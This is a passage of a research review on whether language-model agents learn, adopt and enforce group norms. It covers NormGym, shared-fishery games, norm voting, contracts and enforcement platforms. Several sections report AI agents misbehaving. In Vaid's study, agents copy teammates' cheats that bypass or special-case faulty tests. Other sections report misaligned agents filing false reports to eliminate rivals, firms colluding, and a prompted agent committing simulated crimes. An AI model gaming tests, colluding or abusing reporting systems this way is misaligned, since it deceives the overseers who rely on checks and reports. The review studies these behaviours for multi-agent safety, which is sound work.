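Direct Edit, the module that never states a rule, did best, and its edited messages followed the norm 61.4% of the time on average. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the underlying model, ranging from 5.9% with Qwen3 8B and 11.9% with GPT-5 nano to 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B. Any mistake in the rule it writes carries over into every message it edits. In one case, the norm was to include the phrase "As an AI language model", but the module wrote a long rule about clear, structured reasoning and mentioned the phrase only in passing.

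On six norms with Qwen3 8B, agents using Theory of Mind followed the norm 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Infer + Edit. When the agents also estimated what the members thought of the newcomer, the rate was 21.1%, a difference far too small to be meaningful with six norms.

These rates depend on both inferring a norm and carrying it out. The modules succeeded 60.8% of the time with norms that only required inserting something like a symbol, but 17.2% of the time with norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times. A module could know that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Telling the module the norm, as one condition in NormGym does, would separate the two abilities. Some differences have no obvious explanation. For example, using Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm of starting every message with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but only 1.6% of the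 time when the word was "zorbax".

### Copying habits along with norms

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual background agents habits that the group didn't enforce. For instance, one agent might use a star symbol and another might keep using the word "side". The group's members answered each other whether or not they shared a habit, so the newcomer could in principle tell these habits from the norm.

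All the modules copied the habits, and those that followed the norm more often also copied more. Direct Edit was bound to copy them, since its prompt asks it to match the group's patterns, but the modules that looked for a rule did too. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which take account of refusals, copied somewhat less than Infer + Edit. A more accurate rule didn't prevent copying either, because the modules often listed the habits next to the real norm. In one case where the norm was to include a star, Contrastive wrote a rule that required "velmish" and left out the star.

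Copying everything can be sensible if it has no downside. Suppose a newcomer adds both a lightning bolt and a star to every message, and the group always answers. The newcomer will never learn from this which of the two mattered. Leaving out the star once would show whether it was needed, at the risk of one refusal. None of the modules has a procedure for trying this.

Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or reasoning in twelve numbered steps. Copying these habits would use up much of the limit, which both the newcomer and its module were told about. If they could tell the habits from the norm, they should have dropped the sonnets and kept the emoji. Instead, nearly all combinations of module and model got worse at both following the norm and answering the questions.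 With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the models, both measures fell by more than half.

The drop was largest for the modules and models that had copied most before, which suggests that they kept copying and ran out of room. The sonnets may also have made a small symbol harder to spot in the group's messages, in which case copying doesn't explain all of the drop. Counting the newcomers' sonnets would help separate these explanations.

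People commonly copy visibly unnecessary actions, which psychologists call over-imitation. Both children and adults do it, according to *Over-imitation*, a review by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues. Wynn and colleagues think that children differ from language models because children are selective. *Rational over-imitation*, by Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016), found that preschoolers consider material costs when deciding which unnecessary actions to copy. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* observed children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, and found so much over-imitation that the results fit fairly indiscriminate copying.

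Language models also copy their own group when nobody is punished. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared out points. Agents whose group had a record of sharing equally showed almost no favouritism, and agents whose group had a record of favouring outsiders did the same. This held for all fifteen models. In NormGym, by contrast, newcomers learned almost nothing from watching others comply, but compliance there often means not doing something, such as not using a door, which gives an agent nothing obvious to copy.

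### Fitting in and cooperating

Strong language models can therefore reliably follow an arbitrary norm once they know it, at least when their instructions and the penalties favour compliance. They can also work out some unstated norms, but they tend to learn them from their own mistakes and to pick up habits and imaginary rules in the process. An explicit rule helps them mainly when it is correct. In the debates, imitation without a rule was often safer for weaker models.

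These results do not show that such agents would cooperate well as a group, because the newcomer always joins agents that already agree on what to criticise, punish or ignore. In NormGym and the debates, the newcomer also cannot enforce the norm, so those experiments test only part of what Hadfield means by normative competence.

The experiments also give newcomers little reason to cheat. In NormGym, the penalty for a violation is always larger than any possible gain, and in the debates, a newcomer who violates a norm loses access to useful answers. An agent that would break the norm whenever it was unobserved could therefore score as well as one that had adopted it.

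Arbitrary norms make it harder to measure what compliance does for others. In NormGym, weaker newcomers caused the other agents to take longer routes and earn lower rewards, but they also collided with others more often, so some of the harm probably came from clumsiness and would have occurred without any norm.

Human groups may be harder for language-model agents to join than the groups in *NormGym*, where the background agents follow scripts, or in the debates, where the other agents are also language models. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people settled on shared ways of describing things, and so did pairs of language models. Mixed pairs consistently failed to, even when the models were told to communicate more like people.

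## Do groups of language-model agents cooperate better when norms are stated?

In NormGym, a newcomer joins a group whose norm already works. A group that starts without a norm has to agree on one and then follow it, even when members could gain by taking more than their share. Most language-model experiments on this problem use a simulated shared lake.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called GovSim. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then find out what everyone caught and discuss it. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months.

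Five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month from a full lake indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they empty the lake. Each agent then ends up with about 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have taken over a year.

Overfishing often doesn't benefit even the agent that does it. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10. The lake recovers only to 80 tons, which supports catches of 8 tons each. If everyone then takes 8, the overfisher has gained 10 tons once and loses 2 in every later month, so its gain is gone after five more months. A selfish agent that understood this would hold back for most of the game if it expected the others to do the same.

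The models of 2023 and 2024 mostly failed. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, which included equivalent games about grazing sheep and polluting a river. Claude 3 Opus lasted the full year in 46.7% of its runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 40.0%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never lasted 12 months, and their resources usually collapsed within a month or two.

The instructions set no fishing limit, but the agents could agree on one. In most of their conversations, the more successful models settled on a limit the lake could sustain. When Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations, these models overused the resource by 22%. This suggests that stating a limit helps, although removing the conversations also removed explanations, reassurance and complaints.

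The agreements were also fragile. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing before a newcomer joined whose only goal was its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### "What if everybody does that?"

Piatti and colleagues then told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a specified amount. They call this universalisation, after the moral question that also inspired Kant-Q. Groups survived four months longer on average and collected 29 more units of the resource.

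The added sentence is not a norm, since it doesn't forbid or require anything. It also gives agents the result of a calculation that was hard for most of the models. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The prompt may have worked because it supplied the right number, rather than because it made agents consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. Giving one group only the number and another only the question would distinguish these explanations.

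*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing game with three runs per condition. Large models could sustain the lake's fish stock with or without the added sentence, while smaller models failed without it. One would expect this if the sentence mainly makes up for weak reasoning. In mixed groups, strong models also led weaker ones to behave more like them.

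Agents can survive GovSim's fishing game without a stated norm. Kant-Q's reward learners sustained the fishery for a full year in a reimplementation of the game by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

### Laws and leaders

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harder version of the game. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and permanently drops out if its catch and savings can't cover this. When fish were plentiful, 72.5% of groups had at least one member left after all 12 rounds, and in 52.5% no one starved. The scores can't be compared directly with those from 2024 because the game changed, but total collapse was no longer the usual outcome. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026.

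Rehm also let groups write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. This raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%. With 40 runs per condition, the difference was significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Because the software also enforces the laws, for example by capping catches, the experiment tests the combined effect of stating a rule and enforcing it.

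Laws didn't help when the lake could no longer feed five agents. Groups often drafted laws that would remove a member, but rarely passed them. Voters approved one such law 8% of the time when the ballot preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the preview showed no effects.

Stating a policy may also help even when agents aren't bound by it. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates write fishing policies and the group elects one candidate, but every agent still chooses its own catch. Eight agents play for six rounds, and the fish stock regrows unpredictably. When the agents ran on GPT-4o and were told to be truthful, groups without leaders lasted 1.9 rounds on average and none survived to the end. Groups with elected leaders lasted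 4.5 rounds on average, and 63% survived to the end.

The policies are only one possible reason for this improvement. Four of the eight agents in the elected groups were candidates with assigned values, often altruistic ones, and they fished too. An agent's values can matter a lot. Groups with a permanent leader survived 90% of the time when the leader valued the group's reward, but never when the leader was competitive. The competitive leader alone took about 35 units per round, when the whole group could sustainably take only about 50. To measure the policy's effect, researchers would need to keep the same agents and withhold only the policy text.

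### Villagers who vote on a norm

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this test. Its villagers also share a lake, but they don't know how their effort affects their catch or how fast the fish grow back. Gupta and colleagues hid these facts so that models couldn't just reproduce a solution from their training. The villagers know they must eat a certain amount each day and will die if their savings run out.

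In each round, a villager

1. chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1,
2. may punish another villager by reducing its savings,
3. sees how much effort others made and how well they are doing,
4. updates its own written strategy and proposes a policy for the community, and
5. votes on the proposals.

Everyone then receives the exact wording of the winning policy. No software enforces it, so villagers decide for themselves whether to follow it and whether someone has broken it.

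Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Villagers began with selfish strategies, such as taking as much as possible before others did, or altruistic ones, such as preserving the lake for future generations. Some groups mixed the two. If N is the number of fish left after a round's fishing and the lake holds at most 300, the stock grows by

r × N × (1 − N/300)

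where r is 0.6 in the rich environment and 0.2 in the harsh one. Growth is fastest at 150 fish, when the lake adds 45 fish per round in the rich environment but only 15 in the harsh one. For a group of ten, that is 4.5 or 1.5 fish each.

The main measure is survival time, the number of rounds before the fish stock collapses or the first villager starves, up to a limit of 50. Groups can therefore fail by fishing too little or too much. Gupta and colleagues also measured efficiency, which compares the catch with the most the lake could sustain. They ran each condition ten times.

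In the harsh environment, larger models survived longer when they started out altruistic, while smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting strategies. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 often reached or nearly reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Examples of their norms suggest that DeepSeek-R1 outlasted GPT-4o partly because it lowered its fishing effort sooner. Both models first proposed that everyone fish with full effort. DeepSeek-R1's norm had fallen to an effort of 0.6 by round 10, a level GPT-4o's norm reached only around round 30. DeepSeek-R1 later proposed raising effort slightly and supporting villagers who were close to starving.

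To find out what the norm-making step contributed, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, learning from other villagers, or both. They did this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. These are the average survival times in rounds:

| | Vote on a shared norm | No shared norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Villagers learn from others' results | About 23.0 | 17.6 |
| Villagers don't learn from others' results | 27.1 | 16.2 |

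The full version's average of about 23.0 is an inference. Gupta and colleagues compare the versions without a vote to an average of 20.98. The number of runs in their statistical tests implies that this is the average of all four versions, which would put the full version at about 23.0.

Removing the norm-making step reduced cooperation by about 5 rounds when villagers could learn from each other and 11 when they couldn't. Learning from each other helped little in groups that didn't vote, and groups that voted did better without it. Villagers may copy whoever is catching the most fish, even if that soon empties the lake.

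The benefit varied by model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3. Starting strategies mattered too. Selfish groups with only the vote lasted 38.2 rounds, which means the altruistic and mixed groups averaged about 21.5. Some of the altruistic villagers probably starved because they fished too little.

The vote could help because it gives everyone the same target, passes on what other villagers have worked out about the lake, and sets a common standard for deciding whom to punish. Punishment was available in all four versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stated norm would work without it. Nor does it show whether voting itself matters. To test this, researchers could give a second group the policies that the first group chose, without letting it vote. If both groups lasted equally long, the benefit would come from having the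 norm rather than from voting on it.

### Norms that spread from agent to agent

Norms can also spread without a vote. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024), ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 live in a simulated town and meet in a café. Three of them are "norm entrepreneurs", who start with their own norms and try to persuade others to adopt them. All three oppose smoking indoors and want quiet in public, while some of the other agents like to smoke or talk loudly.

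Each agent has a database of norms written in ordinary language. Each entry also records the norm's importance on a scale from 1 to 100, whether the norm describes what people do or what they ought to do, and whether it is currently in force. When an agent picks up a possible norm from a conversation or from watching others, it checks the norm for errors, duplicates and conflicts with its existing norms. If the norm passes, the agent is prompted to consider it when planning and acting.

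One smoker, Carlos, put out his cigarette when another agent complained, but lit up again 12 minutes later. After a norm entrepreneur objected too, he stored the rule, and the next day he reminded someone else of it. In all five runs, every agent had adopted and was following the norms about smoking and noise by the end of the second day. Tipping after meals became a norm more slowly. The agents were evenly divided on it at first, but two of the three entrepreneurs supported it.

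Conflicts between agents almost disappeared as the norms spread, but the main results include no comparison with agents that had the same conversations without a norm database. The models had also learned in training that people shouldn't smoke in cafés. The experiment shows that stored norms can spread and guide behaviour, but not that storing them works better than remembering the complaints.

Language models can also settle on a convention that nobody writes down. Ashery and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list. Both gain if the words match and lose if they don't. After many meetings, the whole population uses the same word. No agent states or stores a rule about which word to use, so the convention shows only in the agents' choices and the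 record of their earlier meetings.

A group can also show a preference that its members don't seem to have. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* explains that a population can settle on a word that individual agents would be unlikely to choose. Suppose agents are equally likely to start with either of two words, but switch to the first a little more readily after a mismatch. Their opening choices would show no preference, but over many meetings the group would usually settle on the first word.

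Critics objected that the game removes words from an agent's list during play, so the agent trivially repeats the word that remains. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this procedure is standard in such experiments and doesn't explain the collective preference or why small committed minorities could overturn an established convention. The naming game also has no free-rider problem, because an agent gains nothing by using a different word from everyone else. It therefore shows that language models can coordinate without a stated norm, but doesn't test whether they would resist free-riding without one.

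### When practice contradicts the rule

Members of a group may break a rule even when it is clear. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

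Vaid had told every agent not to cheat. The instructions included "Do not modify, delete or bypass tests. Do not special-case test inputs." They also allowed agents to stop and explain why they couldn't complete the task instead of cheating.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It usually obeyed the rule when working alone, but not after it had seen a teammate's cheat in the team's shared record. These figures come from several of the experiments:

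| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no verdict | 64% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

The agents may have treated acceptance as permission. In one experiment, lone agents saw no example of cheating but were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such message. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that had been rejected or had no verdict. A teammate's cheat also shows other agents how to pass a test that every honest solution fails.

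In Bicchieri's terms, seeing a teammate cheat weakens an agent's expectation that others comply, and seeing the cheat accepted weakens its expectation that others think one should comply. The agents knew the rule throughout, so ignorance does not explain their cheating. On this evidence, a stated rule can lose most of its effect when agents see others break it successfully.

However, the effect depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Some models, then, can follow a stated rule even when the group's practice contradicts it.

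Restating the rule helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a warning from an honest teammate in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it showed no verdict.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

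In smaller tests, the habit of cheating carried over within a conversation. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The tendency to cheat seems to have depended mostly on what was still in the conversation, and much less on the notes passed to a new agent.

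Every agent received the rule, so the experiments don't measure how much cheating it prevented. A group without it might have cheated even more. In some conditions, the instructions banned cheating but also told agents that the system would accept code that passed the tests. Agents may have been trying to work out which of the two their developers meant.

It is also unclear how strongly cheating spreads outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real swarm of OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to influence than agents that were following the rules.

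## What keeps agents to a norm they would gain by breaking?

Vaid's agents knew the rule against cheating, and many broke it once they saw that cheating worked. A written rule did little in simulated markets either. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had language models run pairs of competing firms. Each firm repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could profit at their customers' expense by dividing the market between them. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs. Adding a ban on collusion to the prompt brought no reliable improvement. In a third condition, a separate program looked for signs of collusion in the market and applied published sanctions, and severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. (The firms in this condition also received public information about the rules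 and their enforcement, so sanctions may not explain the whole drop.)

One would expect this from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula. Telling an agent about a norm raises p, its belief that the norm is in force, but this makes no difference if C, its own cost of violation, is zero. In that case, something else has to make violations unprofitable or impossible.

### Who pays the punisher?

One option is to let agents punish each other for breaking the norm. But punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem.

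Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023; journal version 2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested whether reward learners can overcome this problem. Groups of five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and agents could punish after each round. In direct punishment, a player punishes its partner, while in third-party punishment, an agent outside the pair punishes one of the players.

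Every agent also had a public reputation score. It rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In some versions, agents used these scores to choose their partners, and popular agents played more games. A good reputation could in principle make up for what an agent lost by punishing.

Punishing another agent reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3, but the punisher received a bonus if the target had defected. When the bonus was 7, for a net loss of 3, no group learned to punish or to cooperate, even with reputations and partner selection. When the bonus was 12, for a net gain of 2, every group learned to cooperate, whatever combination of punishment and partner selection it had.

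In groups with only direct punishment, agents punished many cooperators at first, and defection stayed common until about episode 350. Groups with third-party punishment cooperated sooner and more in the end, and groups with both kinds cooperated most. But groups with only direct punishment earned the highest total reward, because agents in the other groups never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Punishing a cooperator reduced the two agents' combined reward by 13, whereas punishing a defector reduced it by only 1.

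Partner selection had a smaller effect. Agents learned to choose cooperators almost every time. In groups with direct punishment, partner selection raised cooperation and smoothed out a cycle in which agents punished less as defectors became rare, and free-riding then returned. It slightly slowed learning in groups with third-party punishment.

Rewarding punishers solves the second-order problem only if someone supplies the reward and identifies which punishments deserve it. Here the environment did both. Agents in the Classifier Norm Model also earned a bonus for punishing, but they had to learn from the group's record which targets would earn it. Dasgupta and Musolesi also assumed that everyone's reputation was accurate and known to all, which would be hard to arrange among agents that belong to different companies.

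### Contracts that change the payoffs

Agents may not need punishers if they can agree in advance on what a violation will cost. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract before the game starts. The contract specifies payments between the agents that depend on what they do, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts it. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma could agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5:

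| Outcome | Without the contract | With the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, −3 for the cooperator | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

With the contract, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both should also be willing to sign, because they would otherwise both defect and get −2.

Other researchers have proposed contracts that commit agents to particular actions. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that a selfish agent in Cleanup would not agree to clean the river for nothing, but might agree if paid for each piece of waste it removes. Contracts over actions can also be harder to specify and enforce than reward transfers, according to *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023).

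Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can solve the social dilemma in any Markov game where agents see the full state. If one agent makes the proposal and has a wide enough range of contracts to choose from, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest possible total reward. But the proposer can keep the entire gain. In the example, it could add a signing fee of 1, which would leave it with 0 and the other player with −2, the same as that player would get without a contract. The guarantee fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

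They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games, including Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby had to pay the rest of the group. In a traffic game, an ambulance could pay the cars in front to let it through. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts and then learned which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, groups trained this way nearly always earned at least as much as a single controller trained to maximise the total. The exception was Harvest with two agents, which had so much space that they did best when each pursued its own reward.

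The designers wrote the explicit norms in these contracts, and the agents negotiated only how much reward would be transferred. The agents could not break a contract or hide a violation, because the software transferred the reward automatically. As with any penalty in the reward, an agent only had to learn how much it lost by picking in sparse areas.

### Language models that choose whether to have sanctions

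In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a 15-round public goods game played by seven copies of the same model. In each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which was again multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend tokens on each other, and each token either added 1 to another member's payoff or took away 3.

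These punishments are strong enough to deter free-riding. If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens ends up with about 15.4 more than if it had contributed them. Another member can spend six tokens to take 18 from it. But the punisher alone spends those six tokens, so the second-order problem remains, because each member does better by leaving the punishment to others.

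The prompts explained the game without stating a norm or a goal. The last five models in this table are OpenAI "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer:

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
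| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff in a group without sanctions, which is true of any single round.

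However, reasoning may not have caused the difference. When o3-mini reasoned more, its average contribution went up, although the high-effort version ran only once and had the lowest payoffs of all. The reasoning models also all came from one company, so some other feature of their training could be responsible. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to current ones.

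The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the human experiment that inspired this one, participants gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, and nearly all eventually chose the sanctioning group. Every model rewarded more than it punished. Llama 3.3 hardly punished, so its high contributions probably came from a willingness to cooperate, or from the mere possibility of punishment. Either could fail if a determined free rider joined the group. The experiment didn't test this, because each group consisted of copies of the same model.

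### Reporting a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, did mix cooperative agents with determined violators. They built three environments:

- On a social media platform, agents advertise products and compete for the votes of simulated users.
- In a chatbot market, two agents answer the same request and users choose the better answer.
- In a fishery based on GovSim, agents share a stock of fish.

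Every agent's prompt stated the norms, which Ye and Steinhardt adapted from real policies. For example, advertisers must not deceive, and fishers must fish sustainably. Agents could also report each other for violations. In the simplest version, the platform immediately removed any reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half of the agents were misaligned. In some runs, these were copies of a model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code, none of it related to advertising, chatbots or fishing. The honest agents in those runs had trained on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the misaligned agents had prompts to win at all costs. Some of those prompts also hinted at misusing the reports or explicitly instructed the agents to do so.

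The misaligned agents, which were trained on bad data, broke the norms much more often than the honest agents, although both had the same norms in their prompts. On the social media platform and in the chatbot market, they also filed many false reports against honest competitors. The platform ended up removing honest agents almost as fast as violators. Some of the misaligned agents, but none of the honest ones, wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors, so the false reports weren't just mistakes about what the norms meant.

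In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. An honest advertiser, by contrast, is as much a competitor as a dishonest one. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery too, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

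### Keeping a record of who reports honestly

Ye and Steinhardt used a small language model to check reports before acting on them, by comparing the accused agent's recent actions with the norms. Checking helped in every setting, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another without penalty.

They therefore gave every agent a reliability score, which starts at 2/3. After v accurate reports and f false ones, the score is

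(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets the severity of the penalty. If k is 3, the first false report halves the score to 1/3 and the second halves it again to 1/6. The agent then needs 18 accurate reports to get back to where it started. The penalty grows with each false report so that an agent can't make up for repeated false reports with a steady supply of accurate ones.

Reports from reliable agents count for more. Once the reports against an agent carry enough weight, the small model checks that agent's actions, and the platform removes the agent only if the check confirms a violation. The best of these systems wrongly removed half as large a share of honest agents as the simplest system did, at the same rate of correct removals.

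The next table shows how well each system separated violators from honest agents when the misaligned agents were those trained on bad data. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| What the platform does | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks every report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
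| Checks, and removes agents that file false reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Uses reliability scores with equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Uses reliability scores with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing every agent that files a false report worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system. But it did worse than chance in the chatbot market, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes and the small model sometimes wrongly rejects their reports. Escalating penalties gave the best or second-best result in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and misaligned agents.

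The scores only show which agents the platform removed, not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better. The system can act only when an agent recognises a violation and the checking model agrees, so it also relies heavily on both understanding the norms.

### Punishing a crime or making it impossible

Some platforms could instead block forbidden actions before they take effect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared blocking with punishment in a simulated town. The three researchers declare a conflict of interest because they work at CoordX and helped design the record-keeping and blocking system they tested. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published the data from all their runs.

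The town had ten agents, all running on Grok, a model from xAI. Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose Grok because Grok agents had been especially violent in an earlier simulation that they rebuilt for this work. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also intimidate, punch, steal and commit arson. Over five runs per condition, the numbers of crimes were:

| Condition | Crimes |
| --- | --- |
| No enforcement | 191 |
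| Sanctions, with proof from witnesses | 267 |
| Sanctions, with proof from a signed record of every action | 260 |
| Software that refuses to carry out crimes | 0 |

This was a poor test of sanctions because victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. In the next experiment, agents could report from anywhere, and they filed about one report for every three crimes. With witnesses as proof, 42% of reports were proven and agents committed 154 crimes. With the signed record, 92% were proven and agents committed 118 crimes.

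One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes in that experiment and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, but kept committing crimes. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime within one hour of simulated time. Agents also committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them.

Anchor was following its prompt, which told it to "manufacture productive conflict", so its behavior doesn't show that language models ignore punishment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that intimidating someone brought 80 points of influence, while a proven report removed 210. If victims report a third of such crimes and every report is proven, the expected loss is about 70 points, which is less than the gain. An agent that cared only about influence would therefore have carried on too, unless the chance of a proven report rose above 38%.

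The other nine agents committed 28 crimes with witness proof and 11 with the signed record, so more certain punishment may have deterred them. But the agents also knew from their prompts that the record would always prove a reported crime, so the experiment changed the actual certainty of punishment and their knowledge of it at the same time.

Blocking eliminated crime because the software refused every command that counted as a crime. Across eight runs of the first two experiments, it refused 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. In a version that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run switched to punching after they had used up their allowance of intimidation. Preventing particular harms also doesn't make agents work together, and one town without any crime still collapsed because too many agents ran out of energy.

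Blocking also requires trust in whoever operates it. In a final experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform. When that organisation was honest, its ordinary central filter prevented crime as well as CoordX's system did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then programmed the organisation to cheat. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld 55 false complaints against innocent agents. When every organisation independently checked the actions on a shared record, the same cheating led to no crimes and no wrongful sanctions. The design largely guaranteed this result, but it did not determine how the agents reacted. None of them proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it.

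Other recent research supports arrangements that make defection unprofitable or impossible from the start. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite *CoopEval* (2026), in which contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation among language models than repeated play or reputation did. They also cite a simulated marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court.

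### When enforcement can replace understanding

Enforcement can replace an agent's understanding of a norm if software can recognise every violation from the action itself. An agent that can't carry out a forbidden command, or that is automatically penalised for each apple it takes from a sparse patch, doesn't need to know or care about the norm. The designers need to understand it instead, and to anticipate every action that could cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

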